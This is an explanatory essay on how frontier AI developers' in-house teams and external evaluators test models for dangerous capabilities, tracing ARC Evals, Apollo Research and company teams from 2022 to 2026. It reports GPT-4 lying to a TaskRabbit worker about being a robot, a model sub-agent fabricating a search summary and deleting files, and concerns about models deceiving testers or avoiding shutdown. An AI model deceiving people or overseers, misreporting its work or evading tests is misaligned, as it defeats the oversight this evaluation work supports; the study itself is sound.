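# In-house evaluation teams at frontier AI developers and the need for external evaluators

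## What a dangerous-capability evaluation is and who can run one

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as guiding a beginner through making a pathogen or breaking into a well-defended computer system on its own. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the main developers of the most capable ("frontier") models, each have an in-house evaluation team that runs these tests on the company's own models. External evaluators test some of the same models. They include government bodies like the UK AI Security Institute and independent organisations like METR and Apollo Research, which were founded in 2022 and 2023 partly because so little testing of this kind existed.

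As in-house teams have grown, the role of external evaluators has become less obvious. Testing requires someone who is good at measuring the model, and it must also give people outside the company, who mostly cannot see the evidence, some reason to believe the result. These two needs are easy to confuse.

### One evaluation, step by step

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes alongside a model. One virology test in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is short enough to follow in full.

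OpenAI began with a threat model, an account of who might do harm, how, and what currently stops them. This one concerns a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI hypothesizes that lab work is one of the main obstacles, especially the unwritten know-how of experienced scientists and the ability to work out why an experiment failed, so the tasks test troubleshooting. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, supplied 322 questions that PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with a picture, followed by four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects all the true statements and no false ones.

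The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools or further training. Refusals make this harder. Developers train their released models to decline many questions about viruses, and an evaluator can't tell from a refusal whether the model knows the answer. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which gives a deliberately generous estimate of what the model knows. Astra scored 55.78% without this adjustment and 63.11% with it. SecureBio also ran its virology test on a pre-release version of Astra, excluded the refused questions, and got 57.8%.

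SecureBio had given the questions to 36 expert virologists, who averaged 22.1%. The expert at the 78th percentile got 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31% and used as the threshold. All three of Astra's scores are well above it, so the treatment of refusals doesn't affect the result. It does in another of the four biology tests at this level, which has 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.33% as answered and 90% with its 16 refusals counted as correct, so whether it passed depends on how refusals are scored.

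Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests and below it on the fourth, which uses open-ended questions about published lab protocols. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biology as a precaution. It acknowledged that two of the three tests Astra passed may have become too easy to be informative, and that laboratory studies could still change the conclusion.

The term "High" comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which is a safety framework, meaning a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards. (Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Tracked and Critical Capability Levels instead.) OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a "Critical" model, it requires safeguards during development as well. These decisions are made entirely within OpenAI, where a Safety Advisory Group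 makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board provides oversight.

Evaluators can only infer from the virology score how much a model would help someone with weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three developers belong, calls tests like this one "bottleneck assessments" in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Experts name a skill whose absence keeps would-be attackers from causing serious harm, and the evaluator checks whether the model supplies it. If the experts have named the wrong skill, a model can fail the test and still help an attacker in some way that nobody tested. A developer can instead compare a new model with an older one that it has already judged safe, which takes little work but gives only indirect evidence. Or it can have novices simulate a long stretch of the attack, some with the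 model and some without, which measures the model's help more directly but takes far more work.

Some thresholds are described in words, and deciding whether a model has reached one takes more judgement. One way a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is by being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of known browser-engine flaws, but OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled from memory. The company therefore built a new test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Its own experts also watched, without helping, while Astra attacked a real browser. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a build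 that turned out to lack some protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards.

### Why a low score is hard to read

A model that solves a dangerous task absent from its training data has shown that it can do that task. Failure is more ambiguous, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluator may have asked badly. Models that fail on a bare question often succeed once they have tools and better prompts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation method is a claim about only one testing configuration. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats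 any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

Evaluators can quantify how much evidence a clean result provides. Suppose a procedure exposes a capable model nine times in ten and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by ten. If the procedure also raises the alarm on nine in ten harmless models, a clean result leaves the odds unchanged. To work out what a clean result is worth, evaluators need a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the capability, and a measured rate at which the procedure brings that capability out. Almost no one reports that rate, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). The paper's broader point is that a score belongs to the combination of model, elicitation, scoring rule, threat model and sampling. Changing any of the last four changes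 the score, even if the model stays the same.

Developers can address refusals more directly than by adjusting the score. They can test a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. This lets a team measure what the model can do separately from what it will agree to do. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. The helpful-only version fell well short of the necessary ability, and the fully trained version continued to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* distinguishes maximal capability evaluations, which test the upper limit of a model's abilities with safeguards off, from safeguard evaluations, which test what still gets through with them on.

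A helpful-only version of a model does not always score higher than the ordinary version. On one protein-prediction test, the ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version scored 0.35, and OpenAI reported the higher figure. Outside evaluators can test a helpful-only version only if the developer gives them access, as OpenAI did for SecureBio.

### How red teaming differs

In red teaming, people or other models try whatever they can think of to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Red teamers can adapt their attacks to the system they are testing, which a fixed benchmark cannot do. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the findings depend heavily on who the red teamers are, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use. Researchers have questioned whether the results are reproducible. An evaluation is less open-ended,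 with fixed tasks, fixed scoring and a stated threshold, so that a developer can run it again on the next model and compare the results.

Red teaming also takes up expert hours every time, whereas an automated evaluation takes a lot of work to build but little to rerun. Automated evaluations often grow out of red teaming. In the Frontier Model Forum's *What is red teaming?*, Anthropic describes spending more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts over six months of 2023. It taught them to get round its model's refusals, then used what they found to write repeatable, quantitative tests. Anthropic described red teaming at the time as "more art than science".

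According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-teaming exercises also tend to end as soon as harmful text appears, and the reports rarely include a baseline for what the same person could have done with an ordinary web search. Without that baseline, readers can't tell how much the model adds, which is what matters most for misuse. The standard way to measure this is an uplift study, in which one group works with the model and a second group works with web search alone. The difference in their success is the uplift.

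The boundary isn't sharp, though. OpenAI's browser test was a one-off that experts supervised by hand, much like red teaming, and it directly informed a decision about a threshold.

### In-house, independent, government

Three kinds of evaluator run these tests: the developer's in-house teams, independent nonprofits or companies that did not build the model, and government institutes. All three kinds tested OpenAI's Astra. Besides OpenAI's own staff, SecureBio tested its biology capabilities, the security company Irregular its hacking ability, Apollo Research its tendency to deceive and sabotage, and the UK AI Security Institute its behaviour in simulated hacking tasks and safety research. External evaluators need pre-deployment access to test a model before its public release, and under voluntary arrangements the developer decides whether they get it. Google DeepMind undertakes to involve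 external parties "where required or appropriate".

Contractors make it harder to separate in-house from external evaluation. SecureBio supplied the virology questions that OpenAI's in-house team ran on Astra, then did its own testing of Astra. OpenAI says its own staff and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, created the 60 questions on tacit knowledge. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, developed one of the tests for the Critical level. Outsiders also run tests that a developer has ordered. Anthropic said in 2023 that it had contracted a third party to evaluate its model for misuse relevant to national security. "In-house" and "external" can therefore describe who wrote a test, ran it, paid for it or drew the conclusion, and a single test may be in-house in some of these respects and external in others.

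Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) offer the most systematic treatment of which of these actors should do what. Their Oxford memo, *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, concentrates on developing evaluations, but they acknowledge that developing and running them are hard to separate, since evaluators often have to work out an elicitation method on the model they are testing. The abstract lists nine criteria, though the text has eight headings. Four concern the risk: how rare the necessary expertise is, whether the work needs classified information, how urgent it is, and whether the people writing the test have good incentives to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, what technical skill it demands, and how easily others can verify that the test works.

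These criteria favour different evaluators. Developers have the access and much of the skill, and they can do the work cheaply, but they have an interest in favourable results. Government institutes are independent and can handle secrets, but they require a lot of public money. Independent evaluators could be a compromise, but Thurnherr and colleagues point out that if they depend on contracts from the companies they evaluate, they also have a reason to please those companies.

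The memo's procedure first identifies who is capable of developing a test, then asks which of them is suitable. For biological weapons, it assigns government institutes the test of whether a model can give detailed weapons instructions, which involves deep access to the model and possibly classified data. For a trial of whether a model helps people who have only public information, it would have governments fund several independent groups and perhaps also require developers to build their own tests, on condition that others can verify them. That condition matters because a developer's conflict of interest does more damage if a public body would take years to notice that a test doesn't work than if it would notice quickly. The memo offers no measure of how verifiable a given test is, and it says that many of the questions behind its criteria need more study.

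### Five jobs, and what it takes to replace someone

Writing tests is only one of the things an evaluator can do. There are at least five jobs, and different people rely on each.

1. Measuring a model. The first users of the result are the developer's own leaders, who decide on release and safeguards.
2. Developing methods. Someone has to turn a general worry into tasks, scoring rules and elicitation techniques. Everyone who tests models afterwards depends on this work, inside the companies and out.
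3. Verifying a developer's claims, that is, checking them so that people who cannot see the evidence have reason to believe them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, name users, policymakers, investors and insurers as the people who need this. They argue that publishing more would not be enough, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Some of the paper's authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which stand to gain from demand for such checks.
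4. Informing the public. A bare score does little here. By the standard of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report should document the version of the system, the test environment, the tasks, the elicitation, the criteria for success and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a risk.
5. Comparing developers. Companies may implement and score the same benchmark differently, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, so two system cards can give numbers that don't belong side by side. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) is an outside attempt at comparison that works from the developers' own documents and records, among other things, which capabilities each one tested and how.

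Whether in-house teams can replace external evaluators is therefore a separate question for each job. An in-house team replaces an external evaluator in a given job only if the people who rely on that job are served at least as well as before.

In the case of the virology questions, OpenAI's leaders rely on the measurement. They can ask their staff how they got the number, and if those staff have a helpful-only model and more time than SecureBio had, the leaders may lose nothing when SecureBio stops measuring. An insurer relies on the verification and sees only what OpenAI publishes. Better elicitation inside the company makes the published number more accurate, but it gives the insurer no new way to check it. The test doesn't favour outsiders as such, because an external evaluator with too little access to check anything wasn't providing the insurer with much verification either.

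## 2022 to 2023: why evaluators were founded outside the developers

On 9 September 2022, Beth Barnes advertised for a researcher and a web engineer to join her new team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The team was trying to find out how close language models were to being able to take power from people. Barnes had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, but she told applicants that she had managed people for only a few months. Besides Barnes, the team had two full-time contractors and a few part-time ones. The project became known as ARC Evals, and at the end of 2023 it left ARC to become a separate nonprofit, METR.

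That advertisement already contained most of the later plan. ARC wanted measurements that developers could tie promises to. For example, a developer could promise that once a model passes some capability threshold, it won't train a larger one until the current model also passes a threshold for alignment (reliably doing what its developers and users intend). Testing models for developers before release would be "a warm-up to stronger commitments in the future". Meanwhile, the team would test existing models and predict what the next generation could do. It would check its prediction method on older models whose successors already existed.

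Methods for testing models were still crude. When a model got stuck partway through a task, ARC's staff had been writing the next step for it. Then someone noticed that a prompt like "Am I confused?" was often enough to get it going again. A tester who didn't know this would have recorded a failure.

### "Someone's job"

In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in early 2023, Barnes (2023) explained the reasoning behind ARC's team. She said it would be good if it were "someone's job to look at models and decide if they're going to kill us", and her team was trying to take on that job. Other researchers were already testing models for worrying traits. The talk's slides (Barnes and Chan, 2023) mention work on persuasion, power-seeking and how much models understand about their own situation. But most of this testing was cheap and automated, and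 it looked for early signs of danger in future models. ARC wanted people to spend months probing a single model and then say whether it was dangerous.

Barnes argued that if someone builds an AI system that causes a catastrophe, they probably didn't mean to. Either they wrongly thought the system was safe, or they knew it was risky but felt that a competitor would otherwise do something just as dangerous. A good enough test prevents the mistake of thinking a dangerous system is safe. It also eases the competitive pressure, because developers can agree in advance on what they will do if a model crosses a specific threshold.

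These two benefits depend on different things. A developer that wants to correct its own mistaken belief needs an accurate test, which its own staff can run. A developer that holds back because its rival has promised to do the same also needs some reason to believe the rival's results. Barnes spent most of the talk on accuracy, but the second half of her argument also depends on developers trusting each other's results.

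ARC's first line was autonomous replication, meaning whether anyone could get a model, "including via fine tuning", to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. (Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task.) Barnes chose this partly because many threat models include a stage where the model spreads across the internet, and partly because she expected it to come before more extreme abilities, such as a model rapidly improving itself. She acknowledged that this test would miss a model that could help design a bioweapon but couldn't run a server, and a chatbot that slowly pushed millions of users in one direction.

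Barnes showed the audience an example of a failure. ARC had asked text-davinci-003, then one of OpenAI's most capable public models, to modify the program it was running in so that the program would display how much more text the model could take in. The model sensibly split up the job and assigned a copy of itself to find the relevant code. The copy searched the file and got a blank result, but wrote that it had found some matches and sent back a made-up summary. The model also tended to delete all the files on the server. Barnes didn't think fine-tuning alone would fix the model, though she noted that a few years earlier the question would hardly have made sense.

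Tests like this need a lot of human labour. ARC couldn't let a model defraud a real person, so a researcher had to play the victim. People also had to judge whether the model had succeeded at some tasks, and they sometimes helped it past an obstacle to see how close it was to succeeding alone. The expense didn't trouble Barnes much. On the slides, she and Chan suggested asking for about 1% of the cost of training, or $1 million for a $100 million training run. In the talk, she said "at least a few percent".

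Barnes found subjectivity harder to deal with. If a test depends on human judgement, an auditor can fail a company they dislike or pass one they like. She proposed writing down in as much detail as possible what the humans in the test do, but accepted that some trust would always be necessary. She thought any reasonable developer would sign a commitment that really tracked catastrophic risk, and that the obstacles were poor measurement and the difficulty of trusting auditors, so developers also had to be able to trust the evaluators.

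The arguments so far don't require evaluators to work outside the company. ARC Evals gave a reason for that on its early home page, where it wrote that if an AI brings a significant risk of global catastrophe, the decision to develop or release it "can't lie only with the company that creates it". It added that safety standards could reassure people outside the company. On the same page, ARC Evals said it had not yet completed what it considered an authoritative evaluation of any model.

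### The GPT-4 pilot

The most prominent early trial of the plan was on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI gave ARC early access as part of its expert red teaming. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, ARC put the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing before acting, and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a cloud server with a small amount of money and a paid account for querying a language model, could make more money, set up copies of itself, and become more robust.

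ARC broke this down into smaller tasks, including carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, making sensible high-level plans, hiding traces of activity on the current server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. In one trial, GPT-4 messaged a TaskRabbit worker for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

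The model had more help than this story suggests. Barnes explained in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, that ARC had no good way to connect GPT-4 to the internet, so a person acted as its browser and followed the model's instructions to click on things or describe them. She didn't think this changed the conclusions much, because other people were already building browsing tools, and by the time of the interview GPT-4 had them.

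ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at autonomous replication. Barnes gave phishing as an example. The model could write a fairly detailed plan for a campaign, but the plan read more like a blog post warning potential victims, and the model would send the email before building the fake website the email linked to.

This result was limited because OpenAI gave ARC several early versions of GPT-4 but no ability to fine-tune them. ARC's threshold is based on what a model can do after fine-tuning, so the pilot could not establish whether GPT-4 met it. Barnes's team worked around this by hand. Sometimes a person picked the best of several next steps the model proposed. Other times, a person corrected a type of mistake that the team thought fine-tuning would remove, then watched whether the model got further. This gives a rough idea of what a better-trained version could do, but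 it relies on the testers guessing correctly what training would fix.

ARC also never had the version that OpenAI released. According to OpenAI, that version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and both improvements were relevant to what had limited the earlier versions. When it released GPT-4, OpenAI stated publicly that ARC would need to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make a reliable judgement about these capabilities.

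Outside experts did a lot of other work on GPT-4 besides the pilot. OpenAI hired external cybersecurity experts to test whether the model could find and exploit software flaws, and red teamers with relevant expertise examined what it could offer someone seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) thanks 41 red teamers by name and adds that taking part "is not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI". ARC's participation did not imply approval either, and its successor METR later said that the early pilots were not audits.

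The pilot did more for ARC's methods. In a later job advertisement, *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus*, ARC Evals took credit for making people take for granted that someone should test for autonomous replication, and noted that developers had pledged to do so. A job advertisement may overstate its team's influence. If the claim is right, though, ARC had made itself easier to replace, since a developer that has adopted the test can run it without ARC and has better access to the model. Barnes seems to have wanted something like this. In the June interview, she said she hoped developers would do more of the work of arguing that their models fell below the danger threshold, and that evaluators would later check whether the developers' predictions had come true.

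### Apollo's reasons for staying outside

Apollo Research announced its launch in London in mid-2023 with an initial team of eight. It focused on strategic deception, in which a model seems to its overseers to be aligned but is not. ARC Evals tested a wide range of behaviour, whereas Apollo planned to study one problem in depth and to examine models' internals as well as their behaviour. It expected sufficiently capable models to fool every purely behavioural test. Apollo thought having both groups would be worthwhile even if they did exactly the same work, because they would make somewhat different mistakes.

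That November, Apollo Research set out its reasoning at greater length in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), which lists nine things that external auditors add to what a developer's internal auditors can do. Most of them fairly clearly supply either a missing skill or missing credibility, though Apollo doesn't sort them this way.

Four of the reasons are mainly about skill. One, which Apollo calls defence in depth, is that several independent audits are less likely to miss a danger than one. How much this helps depends on how independent the audits are. If two tests each catch 80% of dangerous models and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 96%, because only 4% (20% of 20%) get past both. If the second test misses exactly the models that the first missed, the total stays at 80%. A developer could set up a second in-house team, but two teams that share tools, training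 and managers will probably miss some of the same dangers.

Apollo also expected external auditors to learn faster than in-house teams, because they work with several companies' models, while competition and antitrust law would probably limit each in-house team to its own company's. If auditing became profitable, auditors could spend the money on better methods. Apollo thought they had more reason to do so than a company whose main business is building more capable models. Auditors could also provide technical expertise to regulators who had little of their own.

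Another four are mainly about credibility. External auditors have fewer reasons to want a favourable result. Apollo argued that even at a well-meaning company, internal auditors may go easy on a model because they don't want colleagues to think they are slowing everyone down. External auditors can also be more open about their methods, whereas a developer may feel that competition prevents this. Because they see inside several companies, they can notice that one has an unusually careless safety culture and alert its leaders or a regulator. They can also publish summaries of progress and risks across the industry, which might reassure a developer that wrongly believes its rivals are racing ahead.

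The argument from incentives belongs to both groups. An internal auditor who goes easy on a model finds less, which makes the measurement worse, and outsiders who suspect this will discount the auditor's reports. The remaining item on the list, lobbying for good regulation, is about politics more than testing. Apollo admitted that an auditing organisation has an incentive to lobby for more regulation, whether or not that regulation is good.

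The reasons based on developers' lack of skill could weaken as in-house teams grew, because a developer can hire virologists, build better tools and give its staff a fine-tuned model long before an outsider sees one. Hiring can't make an in-house team independent, so the reasons based on independence would stay about as strong as they were in 2023.

Neither founder was neutral. Barnes ended her talk by asking people to apply for jobs, and Apollo used its launch announcement to ask for $1.4 million to cover its first year. Apollo also offered no evidence that an in-house tester had gone easy on a model, so in 2023 this concern was a plausible guess about how people behave in companies.

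### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how differently skill and credibility affect what a reader can conclude. Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous in some particular way, and that a test raises a false alarm on 5% of the harmless ones. Call the share of dangerous models that the test catches *d*. If the developer publishes every result, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is dangerous even though its report is clear:

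P(dangerous | clear) = 0.10 × (1 − *d*) / [0.10 × (1 − *d*) + 0.90 × 0.95]

The numerator is the share of all models that are dangerous and pass the test. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and pass. If the test catches 80% of dangerous models, the chance that a model that passes is dangerous is 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.855), or 2.3%. If better elicitation raises the detection rate to 95%, the chance falls by about three-quarters, to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.855), or 0.6%.

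Now suppose that the developer withholds half of all alarms and publishes a clear report in their place. A dangerous model can get a clear report because the test missed it or because the developer buried the alarm, and the probability of one or the other is (1 − *d*) + *d*/2, which is 1 − *d*/2. Harmless models also get a few more clear reports, since the developer buries half of the false alarms too. Their share rises from 95% to 97.5%. The formula becomes:

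P(dangerous | clear) = 0.10 × (1 − *d*/2) / [0.10 × (1 − *d*/2) + 0.90 × 0.975]

At 80% detection this is 0.0600 / 0.9375, or 6.4%. At 95% it is 0.0525 / 0.9300, or 5.6%.

| Danger left after a clear report | Test catches 80% | Test catches 95% | Test catches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer publishes every result | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Developer withholds half of all alarms | 6.4% | 5.6% | 5.4% |

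The same improvement in testing now removes only about an eighth of the remaining danger. Readers learn less from a perfect test whose owner withholds half of the warning results than from a mediocre test whose results are all published.

The developer's leaders see every alarm, so they are always in the top row and get the full benefit when their staff become better at testing. An insurer or a government official reading the published report is in the top row only if they have good reason to think that nothing is missing. Even if the developer is perfectly honest, readers who think it would withhold half its alarms will lower their estimate only to 6.4% or 5.6% after a clear report, and the company can't change that by improving the test.

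Honesty can't make up for weak testing either. If an outside evaluator publishes everything but catches only 20% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the reader's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 8.6%. Testing in the GPT-4 pilot may have been similarly weak. OpenAI gave no estimate of how often ARC's procedure would have caught a model that could replicate itself, and the rate could have been low because ARC tested without fine-tuning or access to the final model.

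The example assumes that readers can't tell a test that raised no alarm from one whose alarm the developer hid. If the developer had to publish a list of every test it ran, with the results, readers could see when a result was missing, and a report of no alarm would be worth nearly as much to outsiders as to the company's leaders. Someone would still have to check that the list was complete.

### What the founders thought could go wrong

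Apollo lists eight limits of auditing, several of which would lower the detection rate. One is that a low score is ambiguous, in outsiders' tests as much as in a developer's own. Developers may train their models, directly or indirectly, to pass the tests. Even if they don't, the models that pass every test may include those best at deceiving testers. As a defence, Apollo suggested keeping some tests secret from developers and using them rarely.

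Limited access also lowers the detection rate. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), who included three of Apollo's founding staff, pointed out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that the value of an audit depends on how much of the system the auditors can reach. They also noted that recent audits of leading models had mostly been "black-box", meaning the auditors could send the model questions and read its answers but do little else.

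Apollo also listed limits that concern what happens after the test. A developer could use an audit to make a risky release look responsible, or as a legal defence if something went wrong. It might neglect its own safety work because it expected the auditors to catch any problems. Auditors might be able to say that a model was unsafe but not how to fix it. Auditors who depended on developers' fees would also want to please them, especially since there are so few frontier developers. Apollo compared this to financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, and proposed that regulators rather than developers choose the auditors.

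In its launch announcement, Apollo said that the incentives of for-profit auditing were potentially misaligned and that philanthropic or public funding would be best. But it kept open the option of becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can make a profit while pursuing a stated public purpose. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming one.

The group also listed eight assumptions that had to hold for auditing to be a good use of people and money. Some were technical. Researchers had to be able to make progress on alignment by studying existing kinds of AI systems, and they needed better tools for understanding what happens inside a model. Developers had to avoid training against the audits, and models had to be unable to escape during training, before any auditor had seen them. Others were economic. Audits had to be affordable, and few enough companies had to be building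 the most powerful models that auditors could cover them all. Barnes wanted to go further on timing and have developers pass an evaluation before training a much larger model as well as before releasing one, because using a dangerous model inside the company could be almost as risky as releasing it.

Apollo's first two assumptions were that regulations would come to require external, independent audits, and that they would also require developers to act on worrying results. It saw general goodwill towards audits at the leading developers in 2023 but didn't expect this to last, because releasing more capable models would be both more profitable and more dangerous. If developers could still pick their own auditors, they would favour cheap ones, and safety would suffer.

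At ARC, Barnes wanted to write a good set of standards before governments got heavily involved, persuade some friendly developers to adopt them, and then ask policymakers to make them mandatory. Until the standards were mandatory, an auditor who found something alarming could only make a recommendation, and the developer would decide what to do.

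## 2022 to 2026: how the developers' own evaluation teams grew

Anthropic began building its own evaluation team at almost the same time as ARC did. Logan Graham became head of the company's Frontier Red Team in November 2022, two months after Barnes's job advertisement. OpenAI announced a team called Preparedness in October 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first broad set of dangerous-capability tests in March 2024. Developers could give their own staff things that ARC had lacked in the GPT-4 pilot, such as fine-tuned models and the final version of the model. These staff also worked for the people who decided whether to release models.

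### Anthropic's Frontier Red Team

Graham had been a special adviser to the British prime minister on subjects including AI. In 2020 he co-wrote a paper on how AI developers could make claims that others can verify. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, later led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*. Graham wrote in the CV he gave Congress in December 2025 that he had built the first system for testing whether the most advanced models might threaten national security.

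The team's biosecurity work in 2023 involved 150 hours of expert testing. According to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), the experts first defined which information is dangerous, how someone would combine it to cause harm, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be to be dangerous. An attacker usually needs many correct pieces of information, so one alarming paragraph is rarely enough to cause harm.

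This requirement makes the danger very sensitive to accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan needs ten pieces of information, that the attacker can't spot a wrong one, and that the model's errors are independent. If the model gets each piece right 80% of the time, it gets all ten right 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If it gets each piece right 95% of the time, it gets all ten right 60% of the time. A modest improvement on single questions can therefore make a large difference to the whole task, which a test of single questions will understate.

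The experts worked through a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement that Anthropic applied to its public service. They found that the models could sometimes produce detailed, accurate, expert-level knowledge, rarely in most areas but more often in some. Larger models did better. Anthropic judged that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small but might become a real danger within two or three years. It also found that changes in training reduced harmful answers and that automated filters made it harder to collect the whole chain of information, and it added these measures to its public model.

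Anthropic kept the detailed findings secret because they were sensitive. It was building an in-house team at the time, and in the same announcement it also called for new, impartial third parties to carry out national security evaluations and offered to help other groups do this kind of work.

There are few public figures on the team's size. In December 2024, Sam Schechner of the Wall Street Journal reported that it had grown to 11 people, according to a summary of the article on Ben's Bites, an AI news site. A year later, Graham said he had built a team of 15 researchers and dozens of external contractors. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of staff, so the difference is only a rough guide to growth. Anthropic's current page for the team gives no headcount.

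With so few staff, the team has relied heavily on outside expertise. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) covers a year of work on four model releases. For virology, the team used SecureBio's troubleshooting test, on which Claude went from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year. For hacking, it worked with Carnegie Mellon University on simulated networks of about 50 machines. It recruited some participants for its bioweapons studies through the company Sepal AI. Later in 2025, it worked with Pattern Labs, a security company, on cyber evaluations of Claude 4.

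The hacking tests also show how much effort goes into interpreting a score. In less than a year, Claude went from solving under a quarter of a set of public challenges designed for high-school students to solving nearly all of them. The answers might have been in its training data, so the team wrote new challenges and found that Claude had improved on those too. On Cybench, a harder public benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the challenges within five attempts, compared with about 5% for Anthropic's best model a year earlier. Allowing more attempts raises the expected score. A model with a one-in-ten chance of solving a challenge on each independent try has a 41% chance of solving it at least once in five.

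No model could carry out an attack on the simulated networks by itself. But when the researchers supplied a set of specialised tools, Claude and other models followed simple instructions and carried out an attack resembling a real theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency. Anthropic expected later models to need fewer of these tools.

Company teams could not run some tests. Much of what an evaluator needs to know about nuclear weapons is classified, so the US National Nuclear Security Administration tested Claude in a classified environment. Anthropic contributed methods it had developed for other weapons. This fits the division of labour that Thurnherr and colleagues propose.

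The team has since taken on work well beyond testing for thresholds. In 2025 it had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office, entered Claude in hacking competitions, where it often finished in the top quarter, and measured how much Claude helped staff program a robot dog. By late 2026 Anthropic described the team's subjects as cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems, and its mission as producing evidence of emerging risks and "prototyping defenses against them". Its recent projects include an opt-in service that scans open-source software for flaws, and proofs of security properties in more than 100 software libraries. Some of this work helps defenders directly, but the range of work makes the team's size a poor measure of how many people test each new model.

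### OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI put Aleksander Madry in charge of Preparedness and gave the team four categories of catastrophic risk to track: persuasion tailored to individuals; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and autonomous replication and adaptation. The last was the subject of ARC's work on GPT-4. The team would evaluate and red team models, forecast how the risks would develop, and write a policy for managing them.

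OpenAI's Preparedness team had four members, including Madry, in December 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*. Madry expected it to grow to 15 or 20, about the size of OpenAI's two other safety teams. One of those teams dealt with the risks of current products, and the other, Superalignment, dealt with future systems more capable than people. Preparedness tested the most powerful models as OpenAI developed them. OpenAI does not appear to have published a later headcount.

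Madry was particularly concerned about reassuring results. In a December 2023 talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, he said that anyone who declares that a risk is not yet real had better have a very good basis for it. He also worried about dangers that nobody had thought to test for. OpenAI ran a public competition to identify such dangers and offered $25,000 in credits for using its models to each of the ten best entries. It received hundreds of entries, and about 70% of the entrants stressed the use of AI for persuasion. OpenAI nevertheless removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025 and chose to handle it through other policies.

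OpenAI published the team's written policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023. Under this first version, OpenAI would score a model low, medium, high or critical in each risk category, before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if every score after safeguards was medium or lower, and it would stop developing a model if it could not bring the risk below critical. Mądry told a Senate forum that the team would write regular reports summarising the evidence and recommending changes (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, 2023).

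The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework kept only the High and Critical levels, and OpenAI now judges separately whether a model at either level has good enough safeguards. The tracked categories became biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a list of subjects for further research, so results on the test that ARC had made prominent no longer triggered safeguards by themselves.

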